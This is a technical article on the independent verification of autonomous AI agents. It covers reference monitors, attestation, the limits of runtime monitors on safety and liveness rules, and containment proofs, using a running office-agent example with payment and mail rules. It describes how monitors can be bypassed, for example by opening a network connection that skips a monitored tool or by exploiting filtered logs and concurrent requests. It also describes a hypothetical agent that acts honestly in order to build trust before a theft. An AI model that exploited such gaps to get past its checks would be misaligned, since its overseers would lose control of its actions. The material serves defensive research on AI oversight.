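# Independent verification of autonomous agents by a separate monitoring component

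## What is a separate verifier, and what does it attest?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a file system, a mail server, or a bank's payment interface. In most current agents, a large language model receives the task and the results so far and proposes the next action, which ordinary software then executes. Independent verification pairs the agent with a separate component, the verifier, that checks the agent's actions, or a proof about the software around the agent, against a written rule. The verifier can then issue a statement of the result for parties that did not observe the agent, such as an auditor or a bank.

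The idea of a separate verifier is older than language models. Much of it comes from military computer security in the early 1970s, and some from outside review of spacecraft software.

### An office agent with three rules

Take an agent that does clerical work for a company. It can read files, send mail and pay invoices, under three rules:

- R1: No mail leaves the company after the agent has read a confidential file.
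- R2: The agent makes no payment without a prior approval.
- R3: The agent eventually pays every approved invoice.

One morning's work might run like this:

1. The agent reads invoice 114.
2. It asks the finance manager to approve the invoice, and the manager does.
3. It pays the invoice, and the bank confirms.
4. It reads the salary file, which carries a "confidential" label.
5. It mails the supplier, outside the company, that the money is on its way.

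An ordered record of actions and their results, like this one, is a trace. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable, here R1 to R3 together. The morning's trace satisfies R2, because the approval came before the payment, but it breaks R1 at step 5. If the agent had sent the same mail before opening the salary file, it would have broken no rule, so a verifier needs a record of earlier actions to judge R1. R3 is a different sort of rule, because an approved invoice that is unpaid when the trace ends may still be paid later.

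R1 is also imprecise, since it applies even to the mail in step 5, which contained no salaries. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for coding agents that can apply a finer rule, in which the "sensitive" label follows the data. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then tries the same upload again. The verifier allows the first upload and denies the second. When it cannot tell how data moved, it makes the most cautious assumption, so it treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied the contents.

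A monitor is a verifier that reads the agent's trace while the agent runs. Other verifiers check earlier. Some check a proof about the surrounding software before the agent starts, and others require a proof from the agent before it acts.

### Why check the actions and not the network

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) argue that nobody can formally verify the properties one would want in the neural network that picks the actions, such as good intentions or honest reasoning. They cite experiments in which planted misbehaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer.

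The interface through which the agent acts is much easier to describe. A payment order, for example, might consist of an invoice number, an amount and an account. For the proof, Moon and Varshney therefore replace the model with a "havoc" oracle, a procedure that has no body and may return any well-formed action. They prove that the surrounding software emits only permitted effects, whichever action the oracle returns. For R2, such a proof would cover the list of approvals and the code that consults it. It would hold regardless of why the agent wanted to pay or whether the company had recently replaced the model.

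This limits which rules one can write. For example, an agent that falsely tells a supplier that a payment went out yesterday breaks none of R1 to R3, and Moon and Varshney put truthfulness outside the scope of their method. They also rank their guarantee as "universal", above the "empirical" assurance they assign to red teaming and sandboxes. The guarantee is universal only in the sense that it covers every action that goes through the interface they modelled, so it does not cover a bug in the operating system underneath.

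### The reference monitor

The standard account of what such a checkpoint needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force convened on sharing one computer among people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write programs, because outer defenses don't stop someone who is already inside. An office agent with valid mail credentials and a planted instruction in its inbox is in much the same position.

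The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit the file containing R1 is not subject to R1.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. If the company lets a nightly payment script skip the approval check, R2 now depends on that script as well.
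- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that the check works correctly in every case.

Anderson thought that hiring people to attack the system was no substitute. They may find a flaw by getting in, but the system's security remains unknown if they fail.

Hardware that confines each user's program to its own stretch of memory can still fail the requirements for a reference monitor. Anderson applied them to a computer of the day with such hardware, the HIS 635. For input and output, a program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

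The hardest requirement for present-day agents to meet is probably "always invoked", usually called complete mediation, which means that every action with an outside effect passes through the verifier. Suppose the company's monitor inspects each call to the agent's mail tool, but the agent can also run a Python script that opens its own network connection. Improving the mail check cannot close this gap in R1. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor at the layer that dispatches tool calls has access only to the actions that the agent declares. The *Kairos* monitor instead sits at the host machine's input and output, with no other channel open. Sistla and colleagues run each command in a disposable copy of the file system, record the requests it makes to the operating system, and let the effects through only if the policy permits them.

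### The trusted base

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For R1, it includes the monitor's code, the computer it runs on, and the labels on the files. If nobody labeled the salary file as confidential, the monitor lets the mail through and records no breach.

*Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor with a mathematically proved core, but acknowledges that the application using it must supply correct descriptions of the tools and their effects, the classification of information sources, the rules for trusted lookups and the procedure for issuing approvals. A compromised company directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. No monitor will enforce R2 if the company never wrote it down.

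Moon and Varshney are unusually explicit about what their own proof takes on trust. They trust the policy, the relations that connect their abstract model to the real software, and the assumption that every external effect passes through the modelled interface. They also trust Dafny (the tool that checks the proof and compiles the program) and a small piece of code that hands over the agent's actions. They do not need to trust the AI model, its prompts or its training. This is the main attraction of the approach, because the model is the component the company understands least.

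The list of trusted components can still be long. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy engine in Lean, a language in which a small kernel checks proofs. Their trusted base includes that proof-checking kernel, Lean's compiler and runtime, the system-call tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the host operating system's entire kernel. At best, the part that makes the decision is as small as Anderson required, but the full set of components it depends on is not. This is a practical worry. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

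### What an attestation can claim

An attestation is a statement, usually signed with a cryptographic key, that a named check ran or passed, in a form that others can examine. "The office agent is verified" is too vague to serve as one, because it could mean any of these:

- Trace claim: this trace obeyed the rules.
- Universal claim: no possible trace of this system can break the rules.
- Program claim: this named program ran on this input.

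None of them implies either of the others. A clean trace from Monday doesn't show what the agent will do on Tuesday, when a supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction. It also doesn't identify the program that produced it, since an older release with no monitor, or a careful human clerk, could have produced the same record.

A program claim can be true and still provide little assurance. Suppose a signed statement shows that release 7 of the monitor ran on Monday's trace, but release 7 has a bug that makes it count a request for approval as an approval. The statement is accurate even though an unapproved payment went through. The same bug also defeats the universal claim.

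A proof of the universal claim covers every possible trace of a program text within a model of its surroundings, but Monday's trace came from a particular machine. An administrator may have installed a different version there, or mail may have left by a route that the model omits. Monday's trace can then break R1 even though the theorem is true. The theorem also cannot show that anyone ran the program. Moon and Varshney handle the step from the model to the deployed system in a separate corollary, in which the result carries over only if every outside effect corresponds to an event in the model.

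These claims can be combined. If a proof shows that the office software can never violate R1 or R2, a program claim shows that exactly this software ran, and mediation was complete, then Monday's trace obeyed both rules and nobody needs to read it. The same conclusion follows from a program claim that a correct checker ran on an authentic trace and accepted it. The completeness of mediation, the correctness of the checker and the authenticity of the trace are assumptions, and whatever backs them belongs to the trusted base.

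### Who attests to whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, not a formal internet standard. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. A relying party uses that result and its own policy to make a decision.

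Suppose the company's bank will accept payment orders from the agent only if the agent runs behind the approval check. The company's server is the attester. With suitable hardware, it can produce a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, which serves as its evidence. The bank is the relying party, and an audit firm runs the verifier, which compares the measurement with a list of known-good versions.

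"Verifier" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field. The monitor that enforces R2 verifies the agent, but in this arrangement it is part of what the evidence describes. The verifier is the audit firm's service, which checks which monitor the server loaded and may never handle a payment record.

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. The bank chooses to trust the audit firm's service when it stores the firm's public key. The key lets the bank confirm that a result came from that service, but it doesn't show whether an intruder controls the service. The bank can ask the service for evidence about itself before accepting its results, but somebody then has to appraise that evidence too.

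### What "independent" can mean

A verifier can be separate from the agent in its code, in who has authority over it, in the evidence it uses, or in what causes its mistakes. A verifier that is separate in one of these ways is not necessarily separate in the others.

In spacecraft software, independence is largely organisational. In its 2022 software assurance standard, NASA requires an outside review team to be independent in three ways. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organisation, choose what to analyse and how, and can report findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation controls the review budget.

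The reviews cover both verification, which checks a product against its requirements, and validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. The current edition of standard 1012 from the engineering association IEEE (2025) also covers both. An attestation about R1 to R3 is verification only. Checking whether those are the rules the company needs requires validation.

Managerial and financial independence concern authority over the monitor, and they apply directly to the office. Whoever holds that authority can edit the monitor's rules, switch it off, or cut its computing budget until it inspects only one payment in ten. If this is the team whose targets depend on paying invoices quickly, the monitor is independent in little more than its code.

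Separate evidence is a technical matter. A monitor can avoid depending on the agent's honesty by reading the mail server's log instead of the agent's own summary of its morning. Birkholz and colleagues likewise require that the part of an attester that collects evidence must work so that the part under examination cannot deceive it.

It is harder to ensure that a verifier's errors have different causes from those of the system it checks. NASA expects reviewers with a fresh perspective to catch subtle mistakes that the developers overlooked. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) adds that reviewers should have their own test tools. It says that reviewers who must share the developers' tools should test those tools further, because a shared tool could hide an error.

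The National Research Council also describes review teams with varying degrees of independence from developers. At one end, the US Navy had one laboratory write software for its Trident submarines and a separate laboratory review it. At the other, an "embedded" team works beside the developers with the same checklists and managers, and risks "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". However, the Air Force told the council's committee that the farther a review team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived.

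The Navy's arrangement separates organisations, but even separate organisations can miss the same errors. Suppose an outside auditor checks the office agent by having a second copy of the agent's own language model read the mail server's log. The auditor has separate authority and separate evidence, but the second copy may well accept a forged approval that fooled the agent.

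## What can be decided by watching an agent's actions?

At any moment, a monitor has access only to the trace so far. This is enough to catch every breach of R1 and R2, but even a better monitor could not catch every breach of R3 from it.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of executions, namely those that some rule allows. They define two classes of property:

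- P is a safety property if every execution outside P contains a mistake that nothing later can repair. Formally, for every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β at all, give an execution outside P.
- P is a liveness property if it is never too late to satisfy it. Formally, for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

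R1 is a safety property. The mail at step 5 of the morning's trace violates it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can unsend that mail. R2 is also a safety property, because an approval that arrives after the payment is not a prior approval. R3 is a liveness property because, however many approved invoices are unpaid tonight, the agent could still pay them all tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider call rules of this form "leads-to" properties, since every event of one type (an approval) must eventually lead to an event of another type (a payment).

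A requirement that something eventually happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. For example, "The agent pays every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because if an invoice is still unpaid on day 31, no later action can repair the breach.

Many specifications, including R1 to R3 taken together, are neither safety nor liveness properties. But Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property S is the smallest one that contains P, and L contains every execution except those in S but not in P. L is then a liveness property, and P is the intersection of S and L. In the office example, S is R1 and R2 together, because an agent that has kept both can always still pay whatever is outstanding. The company can have a monitor check S, but it has to handle L in some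 other way.

### An automaton for R2

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider writes safety rules as security automata. Each automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and transitions that give the next state after an action. If it has no transition for the next action, it rejects the trace. One of Schneider's examples, "no Send after FileRead", is close to R1. Its automaton starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and has no transition from there for a send.

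Writing the automaton for R2 brings up a question that the English wording leaves open: may the agent pay invoice 114 twice on one approval? Suppose the company decides that each approval covers one payment. For a single invoice, two states are then enough:

- In "not approved", where the automaton starts, the manager's approval leads to "approved". A payment has no transition. Any other action leaves the state as it is.
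- In "approved", a payment leads back to "not approved", and any other action leaves the state as it is.

Here are a permitted and a forbidden trace, with the state after each action:

| Permitted trace | State | Forbidden trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | not approved | (start) | not approved |
| Agent reads invoice 114 | not approved | Agent reads invoice 114 | not approved |
| Agent asks for approval | not approved | Agent asks for approval | not approved |
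| Manager approves | approved | Agent pays | none (rejected) |
| Agent pays | not approved | | |

In this automaton, the bug in release 7 of the monitor is a single wrong transition, from "not approved" to "approved" when the agent asks for approval.

With many invoices, the state becomes the set of invoice numbers that have an unused approval. The number of possible states then has no upper limit, which Schneider's definition allows. A real computer has finite memory, but Schneider sees no reason to expect practical policies to need much of it.

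The monitor enforces the rule by running the automaton alongside the agent and checking each action just before it takes place. If the automaton has a transition for that action from its current state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor halts the agent.

### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a mechanism of this kind can enforce, if all it can do is observe the steps of one execution and halt it. It has no access to the program's text and no forecast of what the program will do next. Schneider's answer is that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument goes like this:

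1. The monitor observes a single execution. The rule must therefore sort executions one at a time, without reference to what the program might have done on another occasion.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. Suppose the trace so far breaks the rule, but some later action would put it right. The agent might stop before it takes that action, so the monitor has to halt it now. It would then also halt agents that were about to put things right. A monitor can enforce the rule exactly only if no unacceptable trace has an acceptable continuation.
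3. If the monitor halts an execution, it does so at some definite step. Every forbidden execution, even an infinite one, must therefore already be unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions mean that every forbidden execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed execution, which is the definition of a safety property.

R3 fails because the monitor cannot observe what the agent will do later. As soon as the manager approves an invoice, the trace contains an approved but unpaid invoice. A monitor that enforced R3 by halting the agent would have to halt it then, before it could pay. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. An automaton can prevent a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing further.

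Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor of this kind. The 30-day version of R3 is one, because the days keep passing after the monitor halts the agent. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, halting the program does enforce it. The monitor can still detect and report a breach of the 30-day rule on day 31, so an attestation can cover that rule.

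A monitor that judges one execution at a time cannot enforce rules about information flow. Whether the mail at step 5 reveals anything about salaries depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and the trace contains only what it did write. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule about single executions. R1 is such a rule; a monitor can check it, but it is too broad.

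### Monitors that delay, insert or suppress

Most real monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compare monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress its actions, insert actions of their own, or do both. They call monitors that can do both edit automata. They want a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence of actions that already obeyed the rule.

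The main example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. A trace that contains only "take" breaks the rule, but a later payment would fix it, so a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce the rule without also stopping buyers who would have paid. An edit automaton can hold back the "take" until the payment arrives and then release both. If every execution eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any property this way, by holding back all actions until the trace so far is acceptable and then releasing them.

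This only partly helps with R3. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. They proved that edit automata can enforce any "infinite renewal" property if the empty trace satisfies it and an algorithm can decide whether each finite trace does. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do.

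One of their counterexamples also applies to invoices. Suppose the manager approves invoice 1 and then invoice 2, the agent pays 1, the manager approves 3, the agent pays 2, and so on without end. The agent eventually pays every approved invoice, so the trace satisfies R3. But from the first approval on, at least one approved invoice is always unpaid, so a monitor that waited for all approved invoices to be paid at the same time would wait forever.

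The monitor could get round this by inserting actions. It could pay each invoice itself as soon as the manager approves it, and drop the agent's own payment when it comes. That would enforce R3, provided the company doesn't mind exactly when the money leaves. However, the monitor would need the bank credentials, and Ligatti and colleagues list missing secret keys among the reasons a monitor may be unable to insert an action. The monitor would also become the part of the system that pays invoices, so something else would have to check it.

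For language-model agents, a more serious limit is that the monitor often cannot delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues show that if the monitor must pass on each action of a valid trace before it considers the next, even edit automata enforce only safety properties, at least when the program may attempt any sequence of actions. If a trace starts out unacceptable, the monitor has to change it, and then it cannot pass the trace on unchanged when later actions would have made it acceptable. They add that this requirement usually suits interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they go on to the next. Most agents are interactive in this sense.

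A monitor can sometimes fake the result of an action. Sistla and colleagues do this with a disposable copy of the file system, which lets a command read back its own changes before they become permanent. This doesn't work for actions that involve an outside party, such as a supplier, because the monitor has no copy of that party to use. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it.

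In practice, a monitor for an agent will mostly permit or refuse single actions. Refusing an action and letting the agent carry on is more useful than halting it, but Schneider observed that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Ferrando (2026) explains in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that it also complicates record-keeping. Suppose the agent attempts an unapproved payment and the monitor blocks it. In the record of attempts, rule R2 remains broken permanently, so a monitor that blocks whenever that record contains a breach will refuse every later payment, including approved ones. The record of completed effects contains no breach. Ferrando's solution is a gate that checks whether the current request is acceptable given the relevant history, while the audit log keeps the failed attempt. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is risky because it may also erase approvals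 or revocations that the monitor still needs.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Reporting is a different job from enforcing, and a monitor that only reports can say "not yet known". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, make this precise for linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for rules about infinite traces. LTL adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In LTL, R3 reads: always, if the manager approves an invoice, then eventually the agent pays it. Given the finite trace so far, the verdict is:

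- satisfied, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule;
- violated, if no possible continuation satisfies it;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

The first two verdicts are final, and the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches one. Which of them a rule can ever receive depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can become "satisfied" | Can become "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (no outside mail after a confidential file) | no | yes |
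| R2 (one approval for each payment) | no | yes |
| R3 (every approved invoice eventually paid) | no | no |
| The agent eventually sends the manager a report | yes | no |
| No payment of invoice 114 before its first approval | yes | yes |

R1 and R2 never become "satisfied" while the agent can still act, because it could break them later. A clean report on either rule therefore means "no breach so far". The weaker approval rule in the last row becomes permanently "satisfied" at the first approval. It has the same form as an example from Bauer and colleagues, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has initialised.

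The monitor for R3 will return "not yet known" however long it runs. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a final verdict, and every trace is ugly for R3, including the empty one. Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published survey of specifications, and 43 of those monitors had a single state, which always returned "not yet known".

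Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, obtain more information from the same traces by grading the verdicts. For a rule of the form "always p", their logic distinguishes whether p holds always, at all but finitely many moments, infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. Their example is a drone that should stay stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and provides no further information for the rest of the flight. The graded monitor reports a partial violation, and then a partial satisfaction once the drone steadies. All of the formulas that Bauer and colleagues had tested become monitorable in this graded sense. However, the grades that concern the infinite future remain undecided, because no finite trace can distinguish "stable from some point on" from "stable again and again".

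The office has two simpler remedies. It can add the deadline to R3, which makes a "violated" verdict possible, or it can let the trace end. If the company retires the agent on 31 December, the trace cannot continue, and an auditor can settle R3 by looking for approved invoices that are still unpaid. By contrast, Mascle and colleagues note that rules about only the past and present are always monitorable.

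### When part of the trace is missing

So far we have assumed that the monitor sees the whole trace. Usually it sees only part of it, because some actions bypass the monitor or because someone has filtered the record for privacy or speed. Ferrando gives an exact test for whether that part is enough to check a rule. Any two possible traces that look the same to the monitor must get the same answer under the rule. If they don't, no monitor can be right about both from that view alone.

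Suppose the office's log records approvals and payments but not invoice numbers. "Approve 114, pay 114" and "approve 114, pay 115" then look identical, although only the first obeys R2. The monitor can only allow both or refuse both.

Ferrando tested both kinds of failure on a small workflow in which an agent may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident's report. With the full view, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando erased the labels that tie an approval to its incident, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the approval monitor received only the calls to outside tools, it had no record of any approval and blocked both safe requests.

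Filtering can also distort how much time appears to have passed. If a rule requires an approval within the last six recorded steps, dropping routine steps from the record makes an old approval look recent.

When an agent makes several requests at once, two payments may both pass the check against a single approval before the monitor has recorded either of them. To prevent this, the check and the release of the payment must form one indivisible operation. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents every unsafe effect assumes this, along with complete mediation, a correct verdict on every unsafe request, and a block that works.

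### Intent and truthfulness

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions cannot enforce rules about intent. Suppose two agents each pay invoice 114 after a valid approval, one because the company owes the money and the other to build trust before a theft. Their traces are identical until the theft, so until then the monitor must give both agents the same verdict, even though a rule about intent would require different ones.

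A trace can contain an agent's full statement without showing whether it is true. If the agent writes to a supplier that a payment went out yesterday, the truth of that claim depends on what the bank did. A monitor that also reads the bank's log can check the claim because its record now includes the relevant fact, but there is no general way to do this for everything an agent might assert. Dishonesty also depends on what the agent believed. The agent's own statements do not provide the missing evidence. Ferrando treats a model's claim that an action has approval as no evidence of approval.

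### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a well-known obstacle to replacing monitoring, in general, with a single test of an agent's software before it runs. *Notes on Rice's Theorem* (Trevisan and Williams, 2012) states the theorem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. The language a machine recognises is the set of inputs it accepts. A property of such languages is trivial if it holds for all of them or for none. For any nontrivial property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every machine, whether its language has that property.

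The same reasoning applies to R2, which forbids unapproved payments. Suppose a tester could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever make an unapproved payment. For any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then pays invoice 114 without approval. The new program breaks R2 exactly if Q finishes, so we could use the tester to determine whether Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves, so the tester cannot exist.

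The automaton for R2 can monitor the new program without determining whether Q finishes, because it only has to check whether a pending payment has an approval on record. If Q finishes, the automaton stops the payment, and if Q runs forever, there is no payment to stop. More generally, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti and colleagues) combines results from other researchers to conclude that monitors with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis in advance can.

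Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. It rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, including ones written to defeat it. If the company's software has one payment routine, and that routine always checks for an approval first, a fairly short proof may cover every possible run. A tool can also reject any program it fails to prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, which is tolerable if the company can rewrite its own software until the tool can prove it safe. The theorem therefore doesn't make verifying AI agents impossible, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal tester.

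### Why one rule language is not enough

Temporal logic suits R2, which concerns the order of events, but ordinary code is better for checking text, as in a rule that no outgoing report may contain a password. In an October 2026 paper, Ferrando argues that agents need both kinds of monitor on the same run. In the proposed system, each monitor receives its own selection of the trace and uses its own rule language. The system translates the verdicts into a common set (permit, reject, inconclusive or error) and applies a policy to choose a response. In the experiments, one rejection was enough to block an action. Schneider had already shown that halting monitors can be combined in this way to enforce all their rules at once.

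Ferrando tested the idea on an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor let the agent apply a fix only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three. It also blocked any report that the application had flagged as secret. A second monitor, written in ordinary code, read the destination and raw text of each report. Scripts supplied the agent's actions in place of a language model. They made 34 decisions over seven scenarios, and six of those decisions were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they let none through, and neither blocked a safe action.

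In one scenario, the application wrongly flagged a secret report as harmless. The temporal monitor relied on that flag and allowed the report. The other monitor found the secret because it checked the text itself.

A programmer could write both rules in a single Python program, so the experiment doesn't show that two languages are strictly necessary. The better argument for separate monitors is that they let a company reuse existing tools and keep sensitive text away from monitors that don't need it. Ferrando also constructed the scenarios, so the perfect score shows that the parts work together but is little evidence of how often real agents would get past the monitors.

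Ferrando also checked whether the temporal monitor applies its rule correctly. Ferrando reduced the agent's behaviour to six kinds of step, such as a completed approval or an attempted fix, and ran the monitor on all 1,554 possible traces of one to four steps. A separately written evaluator judged the same traces, and it agreed with the monitor on all 5,910 verdicts, one for each step of each trace.

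As Ferrando says, this is not a proof for traces of unlimited length. A four-step trace is too short for either time limit to run out, because its oldest event is only three steps back and even a checkpoint is still valid at that age. Ferrando therefore ran 35 further cases, with approvals up to eight steps old and checkpoints up to five, and the monitor applied both limits correctly in every case.

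Running all 279,936 traces of seven steps would cover every combination that the rule can distinguish. This test could still miss a fault in the internal state that the monitor carries from step to step, because such a fault might show up only after thousands of steps. Ruling it out requires a proof about the monitor's code. The evaluator also implements the same formula as the monitor, so their agreement is no evidence that six steps was the right limit.

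## Can the software around an agent be proved safe whatever the agent does?

Exhaustive tests like Ferrando's cover only short traces, but a proof about the code can cover traces of any length. Moon and Varshney give such a proof for the software through which an agent acts, and call the method containment verification. They model the agent as an oracle that may return any well-formed action, so the proof has to hold for a hostile agent as well as a careless one.

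The proof compares two descriptions of the software, an abstract model short enough for a person to read in full and one that follows the real program. Moon and Varshney show that the abstract model never breaks the rule, and that the program does only what the abstract model could also do.

### The abstract model

Both descriptions have the same form: a set of states, a starting state, the actions an agent may choose, and the events that can occur at the boundary with the outside world. A transition relation lists the possible results of each action. In state s, action a may produce event e and lead to state s′. Every action must have at least one result in every state, so the description can't omit a case. When the software refuses an action, the result is an event with no effect.

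The rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. R2 depends on earlier approvals, so the state has to record them, as it did in the automaton for R2. Let U be the set of invoices with an unused approval, which starts empty. The abstract model then has these transitions:

- The agent requests approval of invoice i. If the manager agrees, the event is "i approved" and i joins U.
- The agent pays invoice i. If i is in U, the event is "i paid" and i leaves U.
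- Any action may also have no effect and leave U as it was. This covers a manager who refuses and a bank that is offline. It is the only possible result of paying an invoice that is not in U.

Π has two parts. First, the event "i paid" may occur only if i is in U before the step and not in U after it. Second, an invoice i may join U only in a step whose event is "i approved". Without the second part, U could contain invoices that nobody had approved.

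Each transition in the list satisfies both parts. This is true whichever action the agent picks, so Π holds at every step of every possible sequence of actions.

### Matching the program to the model

Suppose the real program keeps a database table that lists each invoice with the status "pending", "approved" or "paid", and sends payment orders to a bank. Two relations connect the program to the abstract model. The first pairs states, and a table matches U if the invoices with status "approved" are exactly those in U. The second pairs events. A bank order for invoice 114 matches "114 paid", the manager's click on the approval button matches "114 approved", and an error message matches "no effect".

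Moon and Varshney require three conditions:

- Start: the two starting states match.
- Step: if a program state matches a model state and the program takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the resulting states match again.
- Transfer: if two steps match and the abstract step satisfies the abstract rule, the program's step satisfies the program's rule.

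For R2, the Step condition comes down to a few cases:

| Agent's action | Program's step | Matching step in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approval of 114, manager agrees | Sets the row to "approved" | 114 joins U |
| Requests approval of 114, manager refuses | Leaves the row at "pending" | No effect |
| Pays 114, row is "approved" | Sends the bank order, sets the row to "paid" | 114 paid, 114 leaves U |
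| Pays 114, row has any other status | Returns an error | No effect |

Release 7 of the company's monitor counts a request for approval as an approval, so it fails in the second row of this table, where it sets invoice 114 to "approved" although the manager refused. A matching model state would have to contain 114, but the abstract model can add 114 only when the manager approves it. No abstract step matches, so Dafny, the proof tool, rejects the proof.

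### The soundness theorem

Π_M is the rule on the abstract model, and Π_I is the rule on the program. The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that every trace of the abstract model satisfies Π_M at every step, for every sequence of actions. The second is that the program and the abstract model meet the three matching conditions. Under these assumptions, every trace of the program satisfies Π_I at every step, regardless of what chose the actions.

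The proof goes like this:

1. Take any way of choosing actions and any trace of the program that results from it. If the agent chooses at random, fix one outcome of the random choices.
2. The starting states match, by the Start condition.
3. If the states match after n steps, the Step condition supplies an abstract step with the same action, after which they match again. Repeating this builds an abstract trace alongside the whole program trace.
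4. The abstract trace uses the agent's own actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so each abstract step satisfies Π_M.
5. By the Transfer condition, each program step satisfies Π_I.

Step 3 is an induction, so it works for a trace of any length. For the office, the conclusion is that the program sends a bank order only for an invoice with status "approved", and that an invoice gets this status only when the manager approves it.

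The theorem is about safety only. A program that refused every action would satisfy it, so R3 needs some other argument.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an agent-building framework of about 100 lines. A developer arranges the agent's work as a graph, and PocketFlow moves from node to node along the edge that matches the agent's latest action. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. Only the step limit depends on earlier events, and a counter is enough to enforce it, so the test was easier in this respect than R2 would be.

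Language models wrote the specification, the descriptions and the proofs, and Dafny checked the result. When Dafny rejected a proof, the models could change the proof file but not the main theorem. Moon and Varshney made four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, although one verified rule was empty. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Producing the proofs took much more computation, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) per run.

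Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the translation, but the test relied on the program's own record, so it could not have detected a file access that the program didn't record.

The results show that the method works on a small interface, where checking requires few resources. It is not yet known whether the method works for a typical commercial framework. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a much larger framework, as the natural next step, and regard interfaces with dozens of actions as the real engineering test. Each new action adds cases to the Step condition. For example, if the office agent could also edit invoices, someone would have to prove that editing invoice 114 after its approval cancels the approval.

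### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base consists of the policy, the matching relations, complete mediation, Dafny, and the code that hands over the agent's actions. An error in the policy or the relations can cause harm without making the proof fail. If Π_I doesn't mention amounts, the proof doesn't limit them. If the company states Π_I in terms of the matching relations, and someone has paired a bank order with "no effect", unapproved payments count as harmless.

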